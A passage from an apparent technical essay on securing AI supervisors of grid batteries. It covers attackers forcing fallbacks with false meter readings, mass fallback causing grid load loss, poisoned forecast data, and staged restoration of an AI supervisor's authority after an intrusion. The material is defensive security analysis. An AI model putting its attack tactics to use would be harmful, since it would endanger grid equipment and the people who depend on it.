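Cautious design lets an attacker keep the battery on feeder A idle by sending obviously bad readings. This is easier than a consistent attack, because it may take only one meter and no knowledge of the network. The attacker could also use repeated false alarms to prepare for a later attack. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time for a burglary is during a building's normal hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

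How much this matters depends on how the cost of the fallback compares with the loss it prevents. If the fallback costs $200 an afternoon and the attack would ruin a $50,000 cable, an attacker would have to force the fallback on 250 afternoons to do the same damage. Sending suspicious data that often would also give investigators many chances to find the source. But if a relay would limit the loss to $300, two forced afternoons do more harm than the attack. The fallback is therefore easy to justify only when the loss it prevents is severe.

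A partial restriction reduces what the attacker gains. At the narrowed level of authority, the battery on feeder A may still discharge freely and charge at 1 MW. This is a good defence against an attacker who wants to overload the cable. The owner still loses most of the profit from charging at 5 MW, however, so it is a poor defence against an attacker who wants the battery idle.

An attacker gains little by forcing a system into a fallback that works nearly as well as the AI supervisor. Google's data-centre cooling can return to conventional rules, so forcing that switch would mainly waste energy. But if an AI supervisor makes feeder A run more smoothly, the utility may connect more customers to it, and after a few years the old rules may no longer keep the feeder within its limit. The utility can prevent this by approving new connections only if the fallback could also handle them, but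 then it gives up part of the AI's benefit.

### Many devices switching together

A fallback that is harmless for one device can be dangerous when thousands of devices use it at once. The best-documented examples come from data centres in Virginia and were caused by power line faults, not attacks.

On 10 July 2024, lightning protection failed on a 230 kV line. According to NERC's *Incident Review* (2025), automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second, short enough for the data centres' batteries to cover. But many sites also counted the dips, and a typical setting moved a site to backup power after three within a minute, until somebody reconnected it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and stayed off for hours.

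The total loss was about 1,500 MW. The sudden surplus of power raised the grid's frequency slightly, to 60.047 Hz, and pushed the local voltage up to 7% above nominal. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it.

A larger event on 22 July 2026 shows how one group's fallback can trigger another's. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. After another line fault, 2,970 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two figures. Its operators rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes.

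Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that each site's settings made sense for that site. He attributes the trouble to copying the same designs from campus to campus without coordinating the sites with each other or with the power lines' reconnection sequence. He wants data centres to stop using counting rules that keep a site off the grid for hours.

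AI supervisors from one vendor could have the same weakness. If hundreds of copies use the same alarm threshold and outside data feed, one false value could send them all into fallback together. If 400 average British batteries were discharging about 1,900 MW in total and all went idle at once, the loss would be well above Britain's 1,320 MW limit. If each battery instead waited a random time, up to 30 minutes, before going idle, the loss would average about 63 MW a minute.

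With staggering, half of the batteries would still be waiting to switch after 15 minutes. They could reject new commands immediately and hold their output until they switch, which is usually safe for half an hour, but not if the attacker has already ordered a dangerous output. A battery that is overloading its own feeder should therefore switch immediately, and only the others should be staggered.

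### What to verify before authority returns

After an attack, the data may look normal because the intruder has gone, because the intruder is waiting, or because the false readings are consistent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an intruder is still inside, and 30% of such intruders would cause no alarms. Even if the detector would certainly expose the rest, a quiet period leaves the probability at

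$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 23\%.$$

More alarm-free data from the same detector can't reduce the probability of a false reading any further. An owner who risks a $50,000 cable to earn $200 can accept a probability of only about 0.4%, so the operator needs different evidence.

*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) proposes countering hidden attacks by restarting controllers, with or without an alarm, while another controller takes over. Restarting can remove malicious changes from a controller's memory, but it doesn't help if the intruder has a working password, as staff at the Polish power plant discovered when they began reloading controllers while the attacker was still in the network.

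Chiu (2026), in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, reviewed how factories recover from ransomware, malware that locks computers until the victim pays. Common failures included trusting backups that the attacker might have reached, reusing compromised logins and reconnecting equipment before it was safe. Chiu recommends restarting with the smallest part of production that is both safe and useful, and recording the evidence for each decision. The review did not test a recovery procedure, and a power grid can't stop while its owner investigates, but the same problems arise on feeder A. A workable order there would be:

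1. Save the logs and altered settings, close the intruder's route into the network, and replace passwords and keys.
2. Reload firmware and settings from a copy made before the intrusion, and check the important limits against original documents.
3. Compare the meters with a portable instrument or a separate channel, then make a small change in the battery's power and look for its effect.
4. Remove false readings from the data behind forecasts and learned models, and rebuild any that used them.
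5. Let the supervisor propose set-points without carrying them out, then give it a narrow range, and finally full control.

Each step depends on the earlier ones. A correct meter reading proves little if the intruder can still change the meter's settings, and a supervisor can't be tested fairly while it relies on a poisoned forecast. The date of the backup also matters, because if the intruder arrived three months ago, last week's copy may contain the intruder's changes.

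The trial in the last step has to include difficult conditions. If a supervisor makes $n$ independent decisions without an error, the operator can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. At one decision every five minutes, 25 hours without an error (300 decisions) would appear to put the error rate below 1%. But neighbouring decisions are not independent, and a trial in a mild October week would not test the supervisor on hot afternoons. The operator could replay data from past heatwaves, or keep the narrow limits in place until summer.

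If the supervisor went through all five steps after every alarm and each recovery took a day, 105 false alarms a year would keep it out of service for 105 days. An unconfirmed alarm should need only a quick comparison with a separate channel, and the full procedure should follow a confirmed intrusion.

Operators cannot always wait for a full explanation before restoring authority. Help Net Security reports that after the Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025, an expert panel took until March 2026 to conclude that there had been no cyberattack. Key recordings from the plants that disconnected first were missing. Operators therefore have to base the decision mainly on the present condition of the equipment, and they need to keep high-speed recordings before anything goes wrong.

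Devices also need to return at staggered times, because hundreds of batteries that resume charging together could disturb the grid as much as they did when they dropped out. NERC recommends agreed ramp rates for reconnecting large loads. Under the Australian rules, a solar system that has lost its grid supply deletes its stored commands, waits a minute after power returns and then ramps up. Deleting the commands keeps the system from acting on an order that made sense only before the outage.

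### Operators who rarely take over

Manual control works as a fallback only if operators can still run the system by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes away operators' routine practice but leaves them the hardest situations. CISA and its partner agencies list the loss of manual skills as a risk of relying on AI in industrial equipment, though their guidance doesn't measure how quickly those skills fade. They also warn that staff may misinterpret the AI's output.

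Operators may get little practice at taking over control. If eight operators share the shifts on feeder A and the supervisor hands over control twice a year, each operator takes over about once every four years. By then, the equipment may have changed and the colleague who knew the old procedure may have left.

Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. A drill in which the AI supervisor simply switches off is not enough to prepare operators for false data, because they can still trust the screen. A better drill would show 40 MW on feeder A while a crew at the substation reports 50 MW, and require the operator to decide which figure to believe and what to do with the battery. The screen should sometimes turn out to be right, so that operators don't learn to distrust every normal reading.

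Operators also need practice on the real equipment. Running feeder A by hand for one mild afternoon a month would give each of the eight operators a turn every eight months, at little risk to the cable, and would test whether the fallback works. In a similar test, Energy Queensland changed homes' limits for a quarter of an hour, read the meters and found that many homes were exceeding their limits.
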